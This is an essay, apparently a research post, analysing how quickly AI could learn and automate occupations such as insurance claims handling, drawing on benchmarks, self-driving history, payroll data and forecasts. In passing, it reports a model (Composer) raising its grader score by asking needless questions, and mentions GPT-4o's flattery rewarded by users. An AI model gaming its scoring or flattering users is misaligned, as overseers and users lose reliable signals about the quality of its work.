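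The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Estimates of progress also depend on which tasks are included. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

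The more serious question is how well the tasks represent ordinary work. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, quotes METR's own list of several ways its original tasks differed from ordinary jobs. All the tasks were scored automatically, none involved working with or against other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized mistakes. Witkin concludes that the graph gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because a model that can do 27 hours of well-specified programming can do part of many jobs. But METR's tasks do leave out most of what makes work in a claims office difficult.

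Horizons also vary greatly between fields. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated that they were about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and using a screen, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. This fits Meta's complaint that its models struggled with dropdown menus. OpenAI now advertises GPT-6 Astra as the best available model for using computers, so the gap has probably narrowed. If so, AI companies could largely close the gap once they worked on it.

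### Programmers as developers and customers

Software has automatic tests, but AI has also been used far more in software than in most other fields. The people who build AI models are programmers and use those models all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of coding agents in October at $2,400 a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one researcher in ten used at least $23,000 worth a day. Researchers who watch an agent fail on their own work know what to fix, even if the company never trains on the session. Cursor also trains directly on its users' reactions.

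A company such as OpenAI gets deployment feedback on programming from its own staff, without having to sell anything. It can't get the same feedback on insurance claims this way, because it employs few adjusters. Since programming has both automatic tests and this feedback from use, we can't tell how much of software's rapid progress came from each.

METR's investigation of Anthropic is relevant to Forethought's first phase, in which AI takes over AI research. Mowshowitz quotes the investigation's main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It thought Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration.

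METR also saw no sign that a shortage of data would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. That counts against Reed's view that missing data will slow AI research itself. But METR said it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. And the doubling applies to well-specified tasks.

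### Real assignments inside AI companies

OpenAI also measured how often its agents completed real research assignments on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for assignments that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those that would take four to eight hours. In October the agents still failed more than half the time, on tasks far shorter than 27 hours.

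Naam emphasizes this difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer, and he finds the gap is growing.

Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the code, and Naam notes that an expert in the area might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's figures imply a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of perhaps two and a half hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. If OpenAI estimated its task lengths from its own researchers' speed, the experts' greater speed could explain nearly all of the difference at the 50 per cent level.

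It can't explain the difference at 80 per cent. If the 50 per cent point is two and a half hours and the 80 per cent point is 16 minutes, β in METR's formula is only about 0.6. Success therefore falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the agents must fail at many short tasks for reasons other than length. One likely reason is missing context. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while workplace tasks often aren't. For example, a ten-minute request such as "rerun this the way we did in June" is easy for someone who was there in June, but an agent without that context may fail.

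Some of the failures also happened because the researchers set ambiguous or impossible tasks. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to correct for this, and the 16 minutes already includes this adjustment.

### When a person has to judge the work

Automatic tests can check whether code runs correctly, but the people who maintain a software project also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. In a METR study from March 2026, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI systems. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests, which is the gap Reed cites. Some changes didn't do the job, some broke other code, and some were badly written. The maintainers also rejected about a third of 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and METR scaled its results to allow for this.

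The AI systems in that study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Each received a description of the fault and the project's code, but could not ask the maintainers what they wanted. The maintainers' standards are what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. Open-source projects review code in public, so an AI developer could train a model on years of maintainers' objections, but insurers rarely publish a manager's reasons for sending back a file.

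Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tries to score this kind of judgement in *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), which grades a code change on whether the maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. A company that can score maintainers' judgement, even imperfectly, can train a model on that score. Work that lacked an automatic check can therefore gain one, although a model may then learn to raise its score without doing better work, as Composer did by asking needless questions.

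Research judgement has been harder for models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

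With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the apparent decline may be due to chance. Still, scores showed no sign of improvement during the months when models went from solving competition problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis. The proposals probably left out a lot that the experts knew, such as which ideas had already failed. The labels are also based on opinions of the proposals rather than results of the research, so a model that disagreed with the experts might sometimes have been right.

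METR found slow progress on a similar skill. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This rating is presumably consistent with the researchers' judgment because a design can be competent without being worth using.

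Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. That makes the argument between Reed and Forethought hard to settle, because they disagree about the skills that researchers can measure least well.

### Office work with the context supplied

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers ordinary professional work in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into tasks and supplied the necessary files. Other professionals then compared a model's result with a human's without knowing which was which. In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did at least as well as the human in 48 per cent of comparisons. By March 2026 GPT-5.4 had reached 83 per cent.

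The tasks in *GDPval* had no automatic check of the kind Lean provides, yet scores rose very quickly. This is evidence against the view that AI advances only where a program can mark the answers. The progress may still have depended on human feedback, because AI companies had by then bought large amounts of expert work to train on and many people were using their models in offices, but the results show that this feedback need not be instant.

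*GDPval* tasks come with most of their context. The prompt explains what the work is for, and the attached files contain what the model needs. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI's researchers shortened the prompts and left it to work out more for itself. A *GDPval* task for an insurance adjuster might include the policy, the photographs and the plumber's invoice, but it probably wouldn't mention that the plumber is vague about dates.

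The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gave AI agents 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed. The projects included animation, architecture and product design, and had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agents' work. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of projects.

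That was only a month after Opus 4.1 scored 48 per cent on *GDPval*. AI agents have improved much since, so the 2.5 per cent doesn't show what they can do now, but the gap between the two tests is still informative. Missing context can explain only part of the gap, because the freelance projects also came with a brief and the client's files. The projects were longer, many required visual work, and a single corrupted file or missing part could make the delivery unacceptable.

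Neither test measures what a worker learns from months with the same employer. The *Remote Labor Index* left out projects that required a lot of interaction with a client, and *GDPval* allowed one attempt with no conversation. A human freelancer would usually send a draft and find out what the client disliked.

### Self-driving cars

Driving is the longest-running case of an AI system that learned partly through real use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare it with AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. According to Transformer's summary of their account, self-driving cars followed a similar path but took decades because safety and practical constraints limited how quickly each version could learn on the road.

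A chess program can lose a million games overnight without harming anyone, but a company that puts faulty self-driving software on the road may kill someone and lose its permit. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had already hit. General Motors stopped funding the service the following year.

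Companies therefore expanded in stages. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, tested its cars for years with a person ready to take the wheel, then opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In February 2026 it said it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas and that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver.

Developers of self-driving cars relied heavily on simulation. In 2021 Waymo said it had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and about 20 billion in simulation. Engineers can take a near miss from the road, change the other car's speed or add a cyclist, and run the scene thousands of times. But they need data from real driving to know which scenes to build and how often they occur. A car that handles 99 per cent of simulated emergencies could be very safe or dangerous, depending on how often the other 1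 per cent occur on real streets.

Waymo did much of its early learning without customers. Its own employees sat in the cars, and the company paid for every mile. Driving is therefore clearer evidence that AI needs contact with the real world than that it needs a product on sale. An AI company could similarly pay an insurer to let a model draft claims decisions alongside the insurer's adjusters, without the drafts affecting any payouts.

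### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Part of the delay came from proving that the cars could drive, which is a separate problem from teaching them. Suppose a car has probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, and the miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than p, a company must drive far enough that a car with that rate would have got through without a death only 5 per cent of the time:

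(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, (1 − p)^n is almost exactly e^(−pn), so setting it equal to 0.05 gives pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/p. Conversely, after n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. There were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove, so to show by this method that its cars were at least as safe, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

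The test is also hard to pass. It is designed so that a car exactly as safe as a human driver would pass only one time in twenty. A car twice as safe would pass about 22 per cent of the time, and one ten times as safe about 74 per cent. If one death occurred, the company would have to reach 435 million miles to make the same claim.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so testing for a difference in injury rates takes far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, for which the same test requires only about 4 million miles. A company can therefore show fairly early that its cars injure fewer people, then argue that they probably kill fewer too. An insurer that uses accepted offers to predict the final cost of claims makes the same kind of inference, and in both cases the early measure might be misleading.

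A large service accumulates the necessary miles much faster than a test fleet. If 3,000 cars each drove 150 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in about 20 months. But a company can usually justify a fleet of that size only once the cars are safe enough to carry passengers. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever the company changes the software enough to alter how the car drives. Cursor replaces its model every five hours, so under the same rule it could never collect enough evidence to prove anything about one version.

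Better learning algorithms would not shorten this test. Tom Davidson of Forethought points out in Transformer that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's cars needed. This suggests that much better learning is possible, though the teenager has also spent 17 years watching how objects and people move. But teenagers can get a licence after a short driving test, without driving 275 million miles, because we know roughly how people behave after passing one. We don't yet know this about a new AI system.

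Most office work needs much less testing, because people already tolerate far higher error rates. An insurer willing to accept one serious mistake in 200 claims would need to see its model handle about 600 claims without one. A model that made one serious mistake in every 1,000 claims would pass that test about 55 per cent of the time. The insurer could run all 600 claims at once, so the test would take little more than the six months needed to learn how each claim turned out.

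### Separating the causes

The fields differ in several ways at once, so the slower ones may be slow for reasons unrelated to deployment.

| Field | Automatic check | Public record of the work | AI companies' effort | Cost of errors while learning | Physical action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Conclusive for formal proofs | Extensive | Heavy | Almost none | None |
| Software | Good for function, weak for quality | Extensive | Very heavy | Usually small | None |
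| Research judgement | Little | Mostly finished papers | Growing | Wasted time and computing | Little |
| Driving | Crashes are obvious, other faults less so | Little | Heavy, mostly at specialist companies | Injury and death | Constant |
| Insurance claims | Little until the final cost | Little | Probably modest | Wrong payments and refusals | Occasional inspections |

Driving has most of the disadvantages. It needs sensors and quick physical reactions, errors kill people, and for much of the past two decades companies had far weaker AI methods than today's. In some of those years, a lack of deployment feedback may have done little to slow progress. Physical work is hard for general-purpose models too. According to METR's note, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

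A few cases help separate the effect of automatic checks from the effect of abundant text. One is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. A model can't just read how to win, but a program scores the result. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent, so models can become very good at checkable tasks that nobody has written about in advance.

Writing, by contrast, has more public text than any other field but no conclusive check, and hundreds of millions of people ask AI for help with it. Mowshowitz still thought in November 2026 that AI systems were remarkably bad at writing. That is one commentator's taste, and many users are evidently satisfied. But if he is right, even enormous amounts of text and real use have not been enough to make AI write well, perhaps because users reward agreeable prose as they rewarded GPT-4o's flattery.

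Comparisons within one workplace are more useful because the developer and the models stay the same. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs, 35 per cent of those to launch them, and 25 per cent of those to write code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports further success rates of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

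If automatic checks were the main cause, the agents should have done better at writing code for running a model than at communication, because a program can test whether that code is fast and gives the right output, whereas only a reader can tell whether a message is clear. The kinds of work probably differed in length and difficulty, which might explain why they didn't. Another explanation is that the code has to fit a large private system that only OpenAI's engineers understand, while a message mostly needs information the agent already has. In that case, missing context would hurt the agents' performance more than the lack of an automatic check.

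OpenAI's researchers use these agents constantly, but according to TechRadar, the agents' weaknesses still include research judgement and experiment planning. Lack of use can't explain these weaknesses. A company can learn from failures in deployment, but someone has to work out which decision was wrong, and in research that may take months.

Progress in mathematics shows that AI can reach superhuman skill without being deployed to customers where its answers can be checked conclusively. Both Reed and Forethought would expect the slower progress in research judgement and driving, since both think that today's models learn poorly from scarce data. They disagree about how much experience a learner that doesn't exist yet would need, and comparing today's fields can't settle that.

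*GDPval* is probably the closest precedent for an insurer, because most of an adjuster's work is reading files and writing decisions, and an early mistake would lose money rather than a life. Models became good at such tasks within months once someone supplied the context. The insurer would still have to gather that context from its own office.

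## Employment data, forecasts and an estimate of automation speed

Payroll records are indirect evidence of what AI can do. If AI were already learning whole occupations, employers should need fewer people in them, and payroll records would show the drop. But an employer can have a capable model without cutting staff, or cut staff for other reasons.

METR's time horizons and the comparisons in *GDPval* concern tasks, such as drafting a refusal letter. Automating a claims adjuster's whole job would take a system that handles a claim from the first telephone call to the final payment, with nobody checking each step. Employment also depends on how much work there is. Suppose AI takes over 80 per cent of what fills an adjuster's day. She can then handle five times as many claims, so an insurer needs a fifth of its adjusters if the number of claims stays the same, or two fifths if cheaper handling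 doubles it. Cheaper handling doesn't make pipes leak more often, so claims work probably won't grow much. Demand for software might grow several times over as it gets cheaper, and programmers could then keep their jobs even if AI did most of their present tasks.

### Payroll records by age

The best-known evidence comes from the records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used them to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to July 2025. They kept only firms that had used ADP throughout, so that a firm joining or leaving would not look like hiring or firing. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using earlier researchers' ratings of how much a language model could speed up each task. Software developers and customer service agents are highly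 exposed, while nursing aides are not.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6 per cent, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose by 6 to 9 per cent. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent from its peak.

A firm might have stopped hiring for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher interest rates. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared more and less exposed occupations within the same firm in the same month, which cancels out anything that affected all of a firm's occupations equally. Young workers in the most exposed occupations still showed a relative decline in employment of 13 per cent.

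The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the data to June 2026 and uses a simpler measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent by the same measure. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

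There was no sign of mass job losses. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent over the period, against 6 per cent for the whole sample. The gap among the young came from reduced hiring rather than from more people leaving or losing their jobs, and base pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them do the task themselves. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* puts employment growth in the year to July 2026 at 0.1 per cent in highly exposed occupations and 1.1 per cent in the least exposed.

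### Why experience might protect older workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI first replaces codified knowledge, the "book-learning" from formal education. It may be less able to replace tacit knowledge, which they describe as "idiosyncratic tips and tricks that accumulate with experience". A new graduate in a claims office brings some knowledge of law and an ability to read policies, both of which a language model has. On this account, AI competes mainly with the graduate, and less with a colleague who has learned over twenty years which plumber is vague about dates.

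Employers in occupations more exposed to AI seem to have shifted their hiring towards experienced people. In the ADP data, the young share of new hires fell between 2019 and 2025 by about one percentage point more for each standard deviation of AI exposure. A general hiring slowdown would also protect experienced workers who already have jobs, since firms usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, but it should have hurt older and younger job seekers in exposed occupations equally. The payroll records don't show why employers made this shift.

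Wages give some further support. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) compares pay in American occupations with high and low exposure to AI from 2018 to June 2026. Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5 per cent higher pay in the highly exposed occupations. That return then fell by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the less exposed occupations. The return to an extra year of experience rose by 0.26 points for people three years into their careers, did not change significantly at fifteen years, and fell by 0.12 points at twenty-five.

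The late-career fall suggests that experience doesn't always protect people. Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue that some experience consists of routines tied to older technology, which lose their value when the technology changes. For example, an adjuster might have spent years learning to work around the faults of a claims system that her insurer is about to scrap. Even so, the yearly changes add up to a gain of about 2.4 per cent for someone with twenty-five years' experience, relative to a newcomer.

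### Rival explanations

AI may not be the main cause of the gap. People in exposed occupations are more likely to have degrees, and students who were at university during the pandemic may have learned less. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's share of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. Poorer education might explain that 9-point reduction. But if AI replaces what universities teach, controlling for the share of graduates also removes part of AI's real effect.

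Timing is a further difficulty, as Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. In the ADP data, young employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, because office work survived the pandemic better than work in shops and restaurants. This relative measure has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic gain, returning it to roughly its old level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 points came afterwards and are harder to explain as a return to normal.

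Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates made almost no difference. The effect of remote work is less settled. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained the fall in junior hiring better than AI did. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the calculation on the ADP data, AI explained it better. The two groups used almost the same method, so the disagreement probably comes from their data.

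The gap is also much smaller in a national survey, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2 points there, which is within the margin of error, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Insurance is a financial service, so young claims staff may well face the larger gap even if most young Americans do not.

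The original 13 per cent estimate has held up less well than the simpler comparison. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since improved how they match job titles to occupations. When they apply the strict version of their original within-firm method to the new data, the estimate for the most exposed fifth is less than half its original size and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth remains large.

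### Studies that find little effect

National studies from Denmark and the United States have found no clear relationship between AI and total employment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). These findings are compatible with a large shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57 per cent of them worked in such occupations in 2022. A 19 per cent shortfall in those exposed jobs is at most about 1 per cent of all employment, which a study of the whole workforce could easily miss.

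Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people without degrees, and found no significant rise. Official figures leave out graduates who want a job but are not actively searching. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase.

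A flat unemployment rate makes it less likely that AI has shut large numbers of graduates out of work altogether. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) quotes a similar judgement from the OECD, that the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited". But a flat rate does not show that graduates are getting the jobs they trained for, because someone who hoped to join a claims office and took a warehouse job still counts as employed.

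### Scoring tacit knowledge from job descriptions

None of these studies measures tacit knowledge directly. The 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* used age as a proxy, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues used years since leaving school. In the 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues came closer by having GPT-5.4-mini read ADP's descriptions of 7,514 job titles and give each one score from 1 to 10 for its reliance on codified knowledge and another for tacit knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that scored high on codified knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in those that scored high on tacit knowledge.

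The second pattern survived an adjustment for the share of graduates in each occupation, but the first did not. The scores are also fairly rough. A model can judge from a job description what kind of knowledge the job seems to need, but not how much any worker has. The model's instructions listed medicine as codified because medical schools teach it, although Polanyi used medical students to illustrate tacit knowledge. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) also rates occupations for tacit knowledge and finds more of it among higher-paid workers, but it too rates kinds of work rather than people.

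An insurer could measure tacit expertise more directly by giving the same closed claims to new and experienced adjusters and letting the new ones consult every manual and protocol in the office. If the experienced adjusters still predicted the outcomes better, the difference in accuracy would be a fair estimate of how much their unwritten knowledge contributes.

If tacit knowledge protects experienced workers, that protection may not last. The employment figures reflect the effects of models trained on very few recordings of people at work. An AI company that collected more of these recordings could begin to teach a model what the experienced adjuster knows, and the speed of automation would then depend on how many recordings the model needed.

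### A thousand adjusters for four months

Forethought's plan to record 1,000 people in each job for four months would yield about 333 person-years of work per job (1,000 × 4/12). If a person takes three years to become a good claims adjuster, an AI system would receive about 111 times the experience a human learner gets in that time. How long this takes depends mainly on how much experience the system needs.

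| Experience needed, relative to a human learner | Person-years | Time with 1,000 adjusters | Adjusters needed to finish in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 | About a day | 9 |
| 111 times | 333 | Four months | 1,000 |
| 1,000 times | 3,000 | Three years | 9,000 |
| 40,000 times | 120,000 | 120 years | 360,000 |
| 1.7 million times | 5 million | 5,000 years | 15 million |

The fourth row is about driving. Waymo's 20 million miles on public roads would take 800,000 hours at 25 miles an hour, which is 40,000 times the 20 hours that Tom Davidson assumes a teenager needs to learn. Waymo drove many of those miles to test its cars rather than train them, but it also used billions of simulated miles that this figure leaves out, so the ratio could be too high or too low.

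The last row uses the low end of Reed's guess about AI coding without the internet, which is ten billion hours, or about 5 million working years. That is probably far too high for claims handling, but the gap between the first and last rows shows roughly how far apart the two sides could be.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle in the first three rows. If each adjuster received an extra $5 an hour for being recorded, the 333 person-years would cost about $3.3 million and the 3,000 about $30 million. For 1,000 occupations, the totals would be $3.3 billion and $30 billion. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, so they could afford the $3.3 billion now and perhaps the $30 billion over several years.

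The figure of 111 is generous because the recordings show other people's work, whereas a trainee spends much of her three years making her own decisions. A model would also need some practice of its own.

### Rare cases and slow results

Recording more people helps with rare cases, provided there are more people to record. Suppose each adjuster handles a certain kind of claim once every five years, such as a leak from a neighbour's flat that damaged a listed building. The 333 person-years would contain about 67 examples, which might be plenty for an efficient learner.

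But if only 20 people hold the role, as might be true of specialists in damage to historic houses, four months of recording would yield less than seven person-years. The recordings would include 1.3 examples of the rare case on average, with about a one in four chance of none. Collecting 67 examples from those 20 people would take nearly seventeen years. The AI could shadow one of them, as Forethought suggests. An apprentice also learns this way, but she can ask what her mentor would do in a case that has not come up.

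Recording more people does not speed up results that take two years to appear, such as whether a repair held or how a court ruled. An insurer can avoid some of this wait by using its archive, which already contains the outcomes of old claims. It could use the new recordings to teach a model how adjusters work, and the old files to teach it which decisions turned out well. That may be enough to make a model ordinarily competent, though not to make one that reaches decisions no adjuster would have made.

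### Access, testing and adaptation

An AI company also has to persuade insurers to let it record their adjusters, and both companies have to address employees' concerns and comply with the law. Meta could order its own staff to be recorded, but it still suspended the programme within about two months. Negotiations would probably take longer for an outside company that wants to record a rival insurer's adjusters, along with their customers' bank details and medical complaints.

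The insurer would then test the system on about 600 claims at once, based on the 3/n rule. The test would take six months if claims settle in that time, or two years if mistakes take that long to show.

Then somebody has to adapt the system to each insurer's software, policies and approval rules. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes a study of these costs for computer vision, in tasks such as inspecting food or reading medical images. Computer vision could technically do 80 per cent of the 414 tasks the researchers identified, but it was worth the cost for only 23 per cent of the work, measured by pay. In their example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating this would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost.

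The share of work worth automating would rise to as much as 88 per cent if firms shared the system, with one supplier serving a whole industry at competitive prices. Costs also fall over time, but the study found that they have to fall exponentially for that share to rise steadily.

The costs Brookings gives can be converted into delays by assuming how fast they fall. Suppose an insurer has 40 adjusters who cost £50,000 a year each and spend a tenth of their time examining photographs. Automating that task would save £200,000 a year. If adapting and running a system cost £1 million a year, the insurer would lose money. If that cost halved every year, the insurer would have to wait about 2.3 years for it to fall to £200,000, though five such insurers could share the system and break even immediately. If AI could do the adjusters' whole job for the same £1 million, a single insurer would save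 £2 million a year in staff costs and have no reason to wait. Adaptation costs therefore delay the automation of separate tasks more than the automation of whole jobs.

The study probably overstates the cost of adapting today's general models. The vision systems in the study needed new training for each task, but a language model that can read photographs may need only the insurer's manual and a connection to its software. A system that learned on the job as people do would need even less. The cost of checking that the system works in each firm would remain.

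### Which stage takes longest?

The next table adds up the time these stages take for the claims adjuster. The recording times come from the arithmetic above, and the waiting and testing times are based on how long claims take to show their results. The figures for access and adoption are guesses. Adoption here means the time from the first insurer's successful test until most insurers use the system for most leak claims.

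| Stage, in months | Efficient learner, willing insurers | System needs 1,000 times human experience | Results take two years | Reluctant insurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 3 | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| Recording 1,000 adjusters | 4 | 36 | 4 | 4 |
| Waiting for the last results | 6 | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Testing | 6 | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Adoption | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| Total | 31 | 63 | 67 | 100 |

If the learner were efficient and insurers were willing, the first insurer could rely on the system after about 18 months, and adoption would be the longest stage. The total would fall to 13 months if the archive could replace the wait for results.

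If a system needed 1,000 times as much experience as a human, recording would take three years, more than half the total time. The AI company could cut this to four months by recording 9,000 adjusters, which would bring the total back down to 31 months. It could not do this for a job with few workers, or if the system needed 40,000 times as much experience as a human.

If results take two years, the insurer must wait two years for data to train the system and another two to test it. A better algorithm would not shorten the test. An insurer that relied on an earlier signal, such as the cost of the first repair, could start sooner. It would be risking its own money, which is easier to justify than taking the same risk with patients.

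Reluctance causes the longest delay in the table and is the hardest to estimate. Nearly half of American workers were using language models at work by mid-2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. But they could start using them without asking a competitor for data or closing a department. Five years is probably too long an estimate for adoption in household insurance, where firms compete on price, but it could be too short for a public hospital.

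The stages can overlap. If insurers record their adjusters now and add the outcomes as they become known, the data would be ready when a model that learns more efficiently becomes available. This would cut the total in the first column from 31 months to 21, even if today's models could learn nothing from the recordings.

### Forecasts and their assumptions about data

Forethought's guess that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year is close to the first column without adoption. It assumes a learner at least as efficient as a person and firms that agree to share. The year starts only after a software intelligence explosion, so a forecast of when the adjuster's job will disappear would also have to include the time until AI takes over AI research and the length of the explosion.

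The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the update's authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one AI company.

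Such a date leaves at most a few months to collect data on other occupations after AI has mastered research. If the results of an adjuster's decisions take two years to appear, a system that beats the best adjusters by the end of 2027 would have to learn from decisions made before 2026. The forecast can therefore be right only if old records, simulation and general reasoning can largely replace new experience, or if so few jobs require new experience that "virtually all" is still accurate. Because the forecast is about what AI can do, it could be right even if most insurers still employed adjusters.

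The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its panel forecast when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests.

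The word "every" probably accounts for some of the difference. Suppose there are 300 such occupations and AI has a 99.5 per cent chance of mastering each by a given date. If the chances were independent, AI would have only a 22 per cent chance of mastering all of them by then. In practice the chances are linked, because one better learning algorithm would help everywhere, but the date still depends on the occupation that takes longest to master, which might have twenty practitioners and results that take ten years. The panel also answered in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics. A median of many people's answers does not rest on any single assumption about data, so we can't infer from it how much experience the panel thought AI would need.

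Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's history of self-driving cars suggests that automation takes decades. Sceptics, as Transformer describes their argument, think other real-world work should be automated at a similarly slow pace. This assumes that AI will continue to need far more experience than people do, and that mistakes are too serious for AI to make many of them quickly. Both were true of driving, but the second is much less true of leak claims. Decades therefore seems too long for the adjuster unless AI continues to need vastly more experience than people do. A timeline of decades is more plausible for surgeons and airline pilots.

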